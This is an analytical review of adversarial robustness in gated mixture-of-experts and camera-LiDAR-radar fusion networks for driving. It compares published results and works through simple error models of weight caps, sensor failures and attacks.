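Chen and colleagues report that AdvMoE gains 1 to 4 points over the full dense network, with less than half the computation per image. The gain shrinks to less than a point under AutoAttack, and even under PGD the dense network was ahead in 3 of the 12 combinations of dataset and design. The advantage over training everything at once is much clearer, at nearly 5 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 6 to 7 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The results are therefore good evidence for training routers and experts in turn, but they only weakly support the claim that a network with experts is more robust than one without.

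Zhang and colleagues instead added a training penalty for attacks that change the output of the router's second-ranked expert, so that a switch to that expert does less harm. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 53.7% to 69.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. The robust accuracy figures are uncertain because PGD had already proved unreliable on this design. When Zhang's team mixed the outputs of the hardened network and an ordinary one, accuracy was 67.8% under PGD but only 33.6% under AutoAttack.

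### When the gate stops choosing

A gate can also become stable by always making the same choice. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, observed this in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100. They put a gate and a set of experts in place of either single convolutional layers or whole residual blocks, which contain several layers and a shortcut around them. Most of the networks had four experts per gate, with one or two active for each image.

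Networks with experts withstood PGD better than ordinary ones when both were adversarially trained, but the experts added little without that training. They worked best late in the network. In ResNet-18, replacing only the second block of the last stage with experts gave the most consistent gains, and replacing both blocks in that stage sometimes reduced clean accuracy. Activating two experts per image worked better than activating one.

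Pavlitska and colleagues compared two balancing penalties meant to keep all the experts in use. The switch loss, which is common in large language models, failed to do this. With eight experts, the gate sent most images to very few of them. An entropy loss kept more experts active and usually gave better robust accuracy.

Pavlitska and colleagues then turned off the gate and sent every image through one fixed expert. In the networks trained with the entropy loss, no single expert matched the complete network on clean images. In those trained with the switch loss, several single experts did better under PGD than the complete network with its gate. These experts came from three of five networks, and the best reached 22% to 25%, up to 7.5 points above the ordinary ResNet-18. The gain came from experts that had received most of the adversarial training, so it is not clear support for gate-only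 defences, even though a fixed choice is a perfectly stable gate. The researchers also identified these experts only by testing each one under attack.

In a car, a gate that collapses onto the camera would lose the benefit of having a LiDAR. The entropy loss in *Robust Experts* does not fully prevent this, because it applies to the average weights over a batch of inputs. If the camera gets all the weight on half the inputs and the LiDAR gets it all on the other half, the average is balanced, but every decision still depends on one sensor.

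### What changes with separate sensors

In all of these image networks, the experts read the same altered image, so the router can at best pick an expert that handles it well. In a car, a gate that shifts its weight from an attacked camera to the LiDAR can remove the direct path almost entirely. No router in AdvMoE could do that, so the figure of 37.64% doesn't indicate how well it would work.

A gate trained only to keep its weights gives up that advantage. In the car with two sensors, both sensors start with a weight of 0.5 and the LiDAR gives 0.8. The table shows the fused score under attack, depending on how far the attacker can push the camera's score and whether the attack also shifts the gate:

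| Lowest camera score the attack can reach | Camera weight stays at 0.5 | Camera weight rises to 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.10 | −0.82 |
| −0.5 | +0.15 | −0.37 |

The car brakes if the gate is stable and the encoder is partly hardened, but neither is enough alone. A gate that detected the attack and lowered the camera's weight to 0.4 would make the car brake even with the fragile encoder, but only barely, with a score of 0.08.

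The same dependence between the parts should hold in sensor fusion. A fusion gate usually takes the encoders' features as input, so retraining an encoder changes that input, just as retraining the experts did in AdvMoE. A designer who hardens the camera encoder after training the gate has to retrain and retest the gate.

### Adversarial training of camera and LiDAR networks

Hardening the encoders of a fusion network is difficult. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) tested this on object detectors without a gate. The early-fusion detector combined the camera image and LiDAR depth maps at the input, while the late-fusion detector joined features from two separate encoders. On driving data from Waymo, early fusion had a mean average precision of 0.361 (maximum 1) for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone.

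Training on attacks that altered the whole camera image reduced the precision of early fusion on clean data to 0.200, well below that of the camera alone. It also made the network less robust to the same kind of attack, except for attacks so strong that every network failed. Late fusion became more robust to attacks on the whole image but overfitted to them in a different way, sometimes drawing far too large a box around a car. Adversarial training made a camera-only detector more robust to moderate attacks without harming it in the same way.

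Training on camera attacks also made both fusion networks much easier to attack through the LiDAR. Training on LiDAR attacks had a similar but milder effect on the camera side. One plausible reason is that a network trained on camera attacks learns to rely more on the LiDAR, which gives a LiDAR attacker more influence. The study did not measure reliance, so this is a guess.

Training on attacks against both sensors at once repaired only part of the damage. Early fusion then withstood attacks on the whole image or the whole LiDAR reading somewhat better than the original network, but late fusion was still worse than the original against camera attacks. When the attacker could move only the LiDAR points inside the boxes around cars, every adversarially trained fusion network did worse than the same network without adversarial training. Joint training usually worked best when the training attacks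 were restricted to those boxes, even against attacks on the whole input.

These results are old and come from small test sets, with 202 frames from Waymo and 118 from KITTI. The training also used a fast one-step attack, which may explain some of the failures. More importantly, the study did not try attacking one sensor at a time, as odd-one-out training does. An attack on both sensors at once leaves no clean reading, so it cannot teach the network to switch to the unaffected sensor.

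### Current camera-radar networks

Few fusion networks in use for research have any such training. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar networks as their developers had trained them, using nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings. Two of the networks detect objects and three estimate depth. The table shows how much their results changed under the strongest setting of two attacks, one that blurs the camera image vertically and one that falsifies the distances reported by the radar:

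| Network | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar distances falsified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RADIANT | Detection precision | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection precision | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | +175% | +21% |
| DORN | Depth error | +333% | +17% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +412% | +13% |

Zhou and colleagues describe only Cam&mmWave as having a gated fusion module, and its error grew the most. Even the weakest blur more than tripled the error, from 2.0 to 7.2. The networks differ in too many ways to attribute this to the gate, but the gate clearly did not protect the network. Zhou and colleagues did not report the gate's weights, so it is unclear whether the gate failed to reduce the camera's weight or the radar provided too little information to replace the camera.

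The detectors may be more vulnerable than the table suggests. Their precision stopped falling at about three quarters of the clean value under each of the strong attacks. Only the front camera's images were altered, so if the scores cover all directions, detections from the other cameras would have kept the average up. The blur was also not tailored to the network, and an attacker who could use its gradients might do more damage with a less visible change.

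The radar results show that protection can come from outside the gate. The detectors first look for objects in the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match one of them, which removes many false points before fusion. However, this makes the detectors depend heavily on the camera, and nothing checks the camera in the same way.

### Which parts to train together

Any adversarial training should include both the gate and the layers that combine the streams, because turning down the camera helps little if the later layers cannot work without it. The encoders can stay frozen if the gate reliably finds the attacked sensor and the remaining sensors are good enough to do the task alone. On KITTI, where both conditions nearly held, the odd-one-out defence came within about 5 points of a network that never used the attacked stream.

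A gate that excludes the attacked sensor can at best match that network. With a camera and a sparse radar, this limit may be low, and a better gate cannot raise it. The limit is even lower for a gate that only keeps its weights steady, because it can do no better than fixed weights with the same encoders.

If the other sensors cannot replace the attacked one, the encoders need adversarial training too. The evidence favours updating the encoders and the gate in turn, using new attacks on the current network at each step and including attacks on every sensor. There seems to be no published test of this combination on separate sensors. Such a test should report accuracy under attacks on the gate alone, on each encoder alone and on the whole network, because accuracy can be high under one of these attacks and low under another.

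## What the limits cost when a sensor fails without an attacker

A floor on the LiDAR's weight stops an attacker from removing the LiDAR from the weighted sum, but it also keeps the LiDAR there after its laser has died. Dead, dirty and dazzled sensors are presumably far more common than attacked ones, so a defence that handles them badly can do more harm than good. Every limit on the gate has some drawback of this kind. A gate with a low slope reacts less to a patch of dirt, and odd-one-out training lowered precision on clean KITTI data by about 3 points. A small model is enough to quantify the trade-off for caps.

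### Squared error with two and three sensors

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, with independent errors that have mean zero and variance 1. If sensor k has the weight w_k, the error variance σ_k² and a constant bias b_k, the mean squared error of the fused distance is

$$E = \sum_k w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \Big(\sum_k w_k\, b_k\Big)^2$$

In a benign failure, the variance of one sensor rises to 100, and the gate chooses the best weights that the cap allows. In an attack, one sensor gains a bias of 10 and the attacker also obtains the highest permitted weight for it. On their own, the broken sensor and the attacked one are about equally wrong, with mean squared errors of 100 and 101. The difference between the columns below therefore comes from the weights:

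| Limit on the weights | Error in a benign failure | Error in an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 0.99 | 101 |
| Cap of 0.9 | 1.81 | 81.8 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 4.64 | 64.7 |
| Equal weights | 25.25 | 25.5 |

Without a cap, the gate gives the broken sensor a weight of about 0.01, and the failure adds almost no error beyond that of losing the sensor. When both sensors work, equal weights are best and every row has an error of 0.5. With equal weights, the failure multiplies that error by about 50.

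Let r be the number of attacks per benign failure. Equal weights do better than the unrestricted gate if 25.25 + 25.5r is less than 0.99 + 101r, which is true when r is above about 0.32. The unrestricted gate is therefore the better choice for a designer who expects fewer than about one attack for every three failures.

But those are the two extremes, and a cap between them is usually better than either. Minimising the total error over all caps gives

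$$c = \frac{100 + r}{101 + 102\,r}$$

The best cap is 0.98 with one attack per hundred failures, 0.90 with one per ten, and 0.75 at the break-even point of 0.32 attacks per failure. At that break-even point, a cap of 0.75 gives a total error of about 25 per failure (counting the attacks that go with it), compared with 33 for either extreme. Equal weights are best only if attacks are about as common as failures.

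A third sensor makes protection much cheaper:

| Limit on three weights | Error in a benign failure | Error in an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 0.50 | 101 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.50 | 25.5 |
| Cap of 0.4, which implies a floor of 0.2 | 4.32 | 16.4 |
| Equal weights | 11.3 | 11.4 |

A cap of 0.5 adds practically no error when one sensor breaks, because the two working sensors can take half the weight each. It still cuts the error under attack by three quarters. Lowering the cap to 0.4 forces a weight of 0.2 onto the broken sensor, which raises the error. The braking car needed a cap below 0.42, so it would also have this added error if a sensor broke. If two of the three sensors break at once, the error with a cap of 0.5 is 12.75, compared with 0.98 for a gate without a cap.

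The model is too simple in several ways. It fixes the bias at 10, but without clipping an attacker can choose a larger one, and a bias of 20 with a cap of 0.8 gives an error of 257. It treats attacks as events with a frequency, although attackers pick their moment and respond to the defence, and nobody has a reliable estimate of r. It assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, but fog degrades a camera and a LiDAR together. If both variances rise to 100, equal weights are best and the cap adds no error. The model also treats a dead camera as a noisy one, although a dead camera delivers the same black frame every time. Finally, it measures average squared error, which does not show whether the error crosses a threshold that matters when a car has to brake.

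### What input-dependent weights gain in theory

The table assumes that the gate always finds the broken sensor. In *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) worked out how good a gate must be to have an advantage over fixed weights. They studied two-class problems in which each stream has its own classifier and the system adds the weighted outputs.

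The core of the argument is short. The logistic loss is convex, so the loss of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the losses. If ℓ_k is the loss of stream k alone, then on average over all inputs

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f)] \;\le\; \sum_k \mathbb{E}[w_k\,\ell_k] \;=\; \sum_k \Big(\mathbb{E}[w_k]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_k] + \mathrm{Cov}(w_k, \ell_k)\Big)$$

The full theorem replaces each stream's expected loss with its training loss plus terms for the complexity of the classifier and the amount of data. With fixed weights, the covariance between a stream's weight and its loss is zero. A gate therefore has a bound at least as low as fixed weights if each stream's average weight equals its fixed weight and no stream's weight is positively correlated with its loss. A gate that tends to turn a stream down when that stream is wrong meets the second condition.

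Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe such a gate as provably better than fixed weights, but their theorem compares only upper bounds on the errors. Suppose one sensor always reads 1 too high and the other always reads 1 too low. Fixed equal weights give the exact answer. A gate that switches at random between the sensors is always off by 1, even though its average weights are equal and its covariance is zero.

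An attacker can reverse the second condition, and measuring the correlation on ordinary faults cannot reveal this. In the two-sensor model, if a sensor fails on 1% of inputs and the gate lowers its weight from 0.5 to 0.01, the covariance is −0.48 in units of squared error. If an attacker instead corrupts 1% of inputs and raises the weight from 0.5 to 1, the covariance is +0.50.

The gate that Zhang, Wu and colleagues built on this theory even offers a direct route. It lowers a stream's weight as the stream's energy score rises. For class scores f_j and a temperature T, that score is

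$$\text{Energy} = -T \log \sum_j e^{f_j/T}$$

When all the class scores are low, the energy is high, and the gate treats this as uncertainty. At a temperature of 1, a score of 2 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one gives an energy of −2.1. If an attacker raises the wrong class's score to 10, the energy falls to −10 and the gate gives the stream more weight, even though the stream now favors the wrong class. The same change in the scores therefore helps the attacker through both the direct path and the gate path.

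A newer theorem shows how much fixed weights can lose, though for generative models rather than sensors. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) combine frozen models that each cover one dataset and assign probabilities to data such as text. A fixed gate gives model k the constant weight w_k. The error on a dataset is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the dataset and the combined model. Let ε_k be the divergence when model k is used alone.

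If the datasets have nothing in common and no model gives any probability to another model's data, only model k contributes on dataset k. The divergence there is ε_k − ln w_k. For the worst divergence to be at most δ, every weight must be at least exp(ε_k − δ). Since the weights sum to one, it follows that

$$\delta \;\ge\; \ln \sum_k e^{\epsilon_k}$$

Even with perfect models, a fixed gate therefore has a worst-case error of at least ln K for K models, which is 0.69 for two and 1.10 for three. A gate that reads the input can avoid this loss. When the datasets are disjoint and equally represented, Cortes and colleagues guarantee that its error is no larger than that of the worst single model.

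The closest match among sensors would be a pair in which each works only when the other fails. Most pairs overlap far more, and a fixed gate loses nothing when the models are identical. The theorem's adversary can choose how the datasets are mixed but cannot alter an input to mislead the gate. The result therefore supports adaptive weights under changing conditions but not under attack.

### How reliable the gate has to be

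In the two-sensor model, suppose the gate sometimes gives the working sensor too little weight by mistake. Without a cap, a mistake gives an error of 98, so the gate has to be right in at least 75% of benign failures to do better than equal weights. With a cap of 0.8, a mistake gives an error of 64, and even without an attacker, the capped gate does better than the uncapped one whenever the gate is right less than about 90% of the time.

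Early learned gates were unreliable in this way. In 2019, Shim and colleagues looked at the weights that NetGated assigned in a task with nine motion-sensor inputs, where noise replaced eight of the nine in each corrupted example. The weight on one input, an acceleration signal, was often around 0.4 when that input was pure noise and often low when it was the only clean one.

Their remedy, ARGate+, gives each sensor its own small prediction path during training. If L_k is the loss of sensor k's path, the total loss is

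$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \alpha \sum_k w_k L_k + \beta \sum_k (w_k - t_k)^2$$

where t_k is a target weight that falls as L_k rises, and α and β are constants. The last term pulls a sensor's weight down if that sensor alone predicts badly. A later version, ARGate-L, learns the relation between losses and targets, with the restriction that a higher loss can never raise the target. The extra paths disappear after training.

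With ARGate+, the weight of the acceleration signal lay between about 0.06 and 0.1 when the signal was noise, and mostly between 0.33 and 0.45 when it was the only clean input. The two ranges are clearly separated, but the gate did not exclude noisy inputs. If the weights sum to one, as their targets do, the eight noisy inputs in the second case still held more than half of the total.

The table shows accuracy in percent on a second task, identifying a driver from 15 channels of car data. Uniform noise replaced a random selection of channels in two thirds of the examples, in training as well as in the test:

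| Clean channels in corrupted examples | No gate | NetGated | ARGate+ | ARGate-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| 12 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| 8 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 69.0 | 73.9 |

NetGated was slightly better than no gate when every channel worked, but worse in all three rows with failures, which are the cases a gate is meant to handle. ARGate-L was best in every row. On the motion-sensor task, NetGated was close to the network without a gate and mostly a little better. When at most two channels failed in the training examples and three or more in the test, ARGate+, one of the regularised gates, got 59.4% right, compared with 60.4% without a gate and 64.2% for ARGate-L.

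These are old networks, and the gate that Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested in 2023 did better. They compared it with late fusion using fixed weights on two sets of indoor scenes (colour and depth images) and two sets of images with text. The noise condition corrupted half of the inputs, with strong random noise for images and blanks for text. Accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset | Clean, fixed weights | Clean, adaptive | Noise, fixed weights | Noise, adaptive |
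| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYU Depth V2 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| SUN RGB-D | 62.1 | 62.1 | 47.3 | 48.6 |
| Food-101 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| MVSA | 76.9 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 61.3 |

The adaptive version was never worse, and noise increased its lead on every dataset. The adaptive weights may not explain this, because training also included a penalty that ties a sample's weight to how hard the sample was to learn. In a separate run on NYU Depth V2 with the same noise, accuracy was 51.9% with neither component, 55.1% with the adaptive weights alone, 55.4% with the penalty alone and 55.8% with both. If the penalty-only version fused with fixed weights, as its label implies, better training produced most of the gain without a gate. Another adaptive method, TMC, scored 45.7% on SUN RGB-D under noise, lower than fixed weights.

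### The outage tests of August 2026

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested three ways of combining two classifiers. The first averages their probabilities. The second weights each classifier by its confidence, the probability it gives to its preferred class. The third, competence gating, uses

$$w_k \;\propto\; e^{-\beta\, d_k} \cdot \text{confidence}_k$$

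where d_k measures how far the stream's recent inputs have drifted from the data on which the classifier was known to work, and β sets the strength. To estimate d_k, a separate classifier tries to tell recent inputs from the original ones. This needs no correct answers.

None of the three systems is a vehicle. One predicts which Reddit posts about climate will attract a strong response, from text and data about the author. One classifies posts from a Kyiv news channel as distress or support, from text and reader behaviour. The third is CMU-MOSI, the film reviews from the odd-one-out tests, with language in one stream and sound and video in the other. In the simulated outages, Shakhovska and colleagues shifted, rescaled and added noise to one stream. The table gives the share of wrong answers, and the oracle uses only the best single stream:

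| System | Failed stream | Average | Confidence | Competence | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | None | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.234 |
| | Text | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| | Author data | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.240 | 0.234 |
| Kyiv channel | None | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.227 | 0.221 |
| | Text | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.482 | 0.345 |
| | Behaviour | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.230 | 0.221 |
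| CMU-MOSI | None | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| | Language | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| | Sound and video | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.322 | 0.334 |

Competence gating recovered most of the loss in four of the six outages. In the Reddit text outage, it cut the error from 0.450 to 0.309, close to the oracle's 0.294. In the Kyiv text outage, it did not help. The oracle's error of 0.345 shows that ignoring the text would have helped a lot there, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the remaining stream was too weak for any gate to help. The behaviour stream was also drifting, so the gate probably reduced the weight of both streams and left their balance much the same. Competence gating also raised the error on intact Reddit data from 0.227 to 0.254, although the paper says it does no harm when nothing has failed.

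The columns for averaging and confidence weighting are identical because the two methods always make the same decision when there are two streams and two classes. If stream k gives the first class a probability of 1/2 + d_k, averaging chooses that class when d₁ + d₂ is positive, and confidence weighting chooses it when the sum of (1/2 + |d_k|)d_k is positive. Each term in the second sum rises with d_k, and reversing the sign of d_k only reverses the sign of the term, so the two sums have the same sign. Shakhovska and colleagues interpret the match as evidence that broken streams stay confident, but the columns would match whether they did or not. The test therefore doesn't show how well confidence would work in a gate where it could change the decision.

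Drift is useful as a basis for trust because it depends on many recent inputs, so an attacker who alters one reading hardly changes it. For the same reason, it cannot reduce a stream's weight in response to a single altered reading, and an attacker can still exploit the confidence factor.

### Failures of cameras and LiDARs

The most direct comparison for cars is from 2023. Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, took detectors that merge the boxes proposed by a camera network and a LiDAR network, and added a gate that adjusts the confidence of each box. The gate reads how much each network's output varies over ten runs with random parts switched off. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty, for two choices of LiDAR network:

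| Condition | SECOND, no gate | SECOND, gate | PointPillar, no gate | PointPillar, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear (KITTI) | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Camera dazzled | 78.3 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| PGD on the camera image | 77.7 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| Clear (STF) | 48.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| Dense fog | 31.9 | 35.5 | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| Snow | 41.1 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 40.3 |

With the SECOND network, the gate removed nearly all the damage from a bright spot on the camera image but almost none of the damage from PGD, even though PGD seems to have targeted the camera network and not the gate. The PointPillar version gained more under PGD but lost over a point on clear KITTI data. The ten runs slowed the camera network from about 40 frames per second to 6. Lou and colleagues also retrained the single-sensor networks to make the runs possible, so the gate is not the only difference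 between the columns.

Comparisons of adaptive and fixed weights in otherwise identical camera-LiDAR networks are hard to find among papers from 2025 and 2026, which mostly measure how much performance a system keeps when a sensor fails. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained an adaptive network while randomly removing a sensor, with a probability of 15%. The network kept 87.9% of its nuScenes detection score, a combined measure of precision and box quality, without its cameras and 79.7% without its LiDAR. Average precision fell further, to 85.2% of the original without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR. These figures are relative to the network's own results with all sensors, so they don't show how much the adaptive weights contributed. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that BEVFusion, a common detector that merges data from both sensors into a map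 seen from above, also depended more on LiDAR. A clean LiDAR largely made up for a covered camera, while losing the LiDAR sharply reduced detection.

Because of this imbalance, a cap on the LiDAR reduces performance more when the camera fails than a cap on the camera does when the LiDAR fails. The LiDAR could handle most of the task alone if the cap didn't keep it from taking over, while the camera is a poor replacement for the LiDAR even without a cap.

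Some recent designs move even further from capped weights. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses a camera, LiDAR or fused branch separately for each possible object, because distance and occlusion affect single objects while weather affects the whole scene. Choosing a single-sensor branch amounts to giving that sensor a weight of one, which a cap would rule out. A cap on the average weight over the scene would not stop an attacker, who needs to affect only the object that the car is about to hit.

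Other designs do not change the weights. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) replaces ordinary BEVFusion-style merging with a module that can handle a missing or corrupted sensor, and reports large gains. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) corrects the merged map after fusion, suppressing damaged regions and restoring weak signals. On nuScenes this added 1.2% when cameras dropped out and 4.4% in low light. Methods like these could in principle work behind a capped gate and recover part of the performance lost to the cap, but neither result comes from a test with an attacker.

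### Relaxing the cap when a sensor breaks

A designer can also keep the cap but suspend it when there is good evidence of a fault. Sensor hardware can often report missing data, an overheated chip or a stopped motor, and the system could then set that sensor's weight to zero. In the two-sensor model with a cap of 0.8, an override that catches 90% of failures lowers the average error in a benign failure from 4.64 to 1.36.

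Dirt and fog trigger no hardware alarm, so the override misses many failures that matter. Attackers can also exploit it. If a false report switches off the clean sensor, the attacked one gets all the weight and the error under attack is 101 again. The damage stays limited if each report can lower only the weight of the sensor that sent it and travels on a channel that the other sensors cannot reach. An attacker with access to the camera could then at most switch off the camera. An attack on both sensors would still succeed if it dazzled the LiDAR until it reported a genuine fault and also tampered with the camera. To cover that case, the car could slow down or stop whenever only one sensor remains. There seems to be no published test of such an override under attack.

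*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) suggests a way to avoid the override. It adds small modules that repair a corrupted sensor's data before fusion, keeps the encoders, router and detector fixed, and reports better robustness to corruption on KITTI-C and nuScenes. In the model, a repair that cut the broken sensor's variance from 100 to 10 would lower the error under a cap of 0.8 from 4.64 to 1.04. But a repair module is another network that reads the attacked stream, and an attacker could try to make it produce a convincing false reading.

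A system could also leave the weights free while the sensors agree and tighten the cap when they disagree, but with two sensors this helps very little. Suppose the gate has no cap until the readings differ by more than 5, and then switches to equal weights. An attack with a bias of 10 almost always triggers the switch, which holds the error to about 25.5. But a broken sensor with a variance of 100 also differs from the working one by a root mean square of about 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the rule gives an error of 24.5 in a benign failure, barely below the 25.25 of permanent equal weights, because the most damaging failures are the ones that trigger the switch.

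With three sensors, the gate can lower the cap on just the sensor that disagrees with the other two, whether it has failed or been attacked. This works as long as the other two are right. At night, a blinded camera and a false radar reading can agree with each other and cause the gate to lower the cap on a correct LiDAR.

A fusion system can limit how quickly a sensor regains weight after a fault. Shakhovska and colleagues propose, but did not test, a strict version in which a system that has left its safe operating conditions may return to them only after passing all its checks again. A simple version lets no weight rise by more than 0.01 per frame, so a single false frame could raise a sensor's weight only from 0.5 to 0.51, however much the reading changed. At ten frames per second, an attacker would need to keep up the deception for five seconds to gain all the weight.

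Because the weights sum to one, the LiDAR's weight in a two-sensor system can fall only as fast as the camera's rises. Suppose a car leaves a dark tunnel with a weight of 0.1 on the camera and 0.9 on the LiDAR, and the LiDAR fails just as the car exits. The camera's weight takes eight seconds to rise to 0.9. The mean squared error starts at 81 and averages about 31 over that time, even though the camera has worked perfectly since the exit. A third sensor eases the problem, because two weights can then rise at once. Slow recovery also lets an attacker keep a healthy sensor out of use just by causing a brief fault every few seconds.
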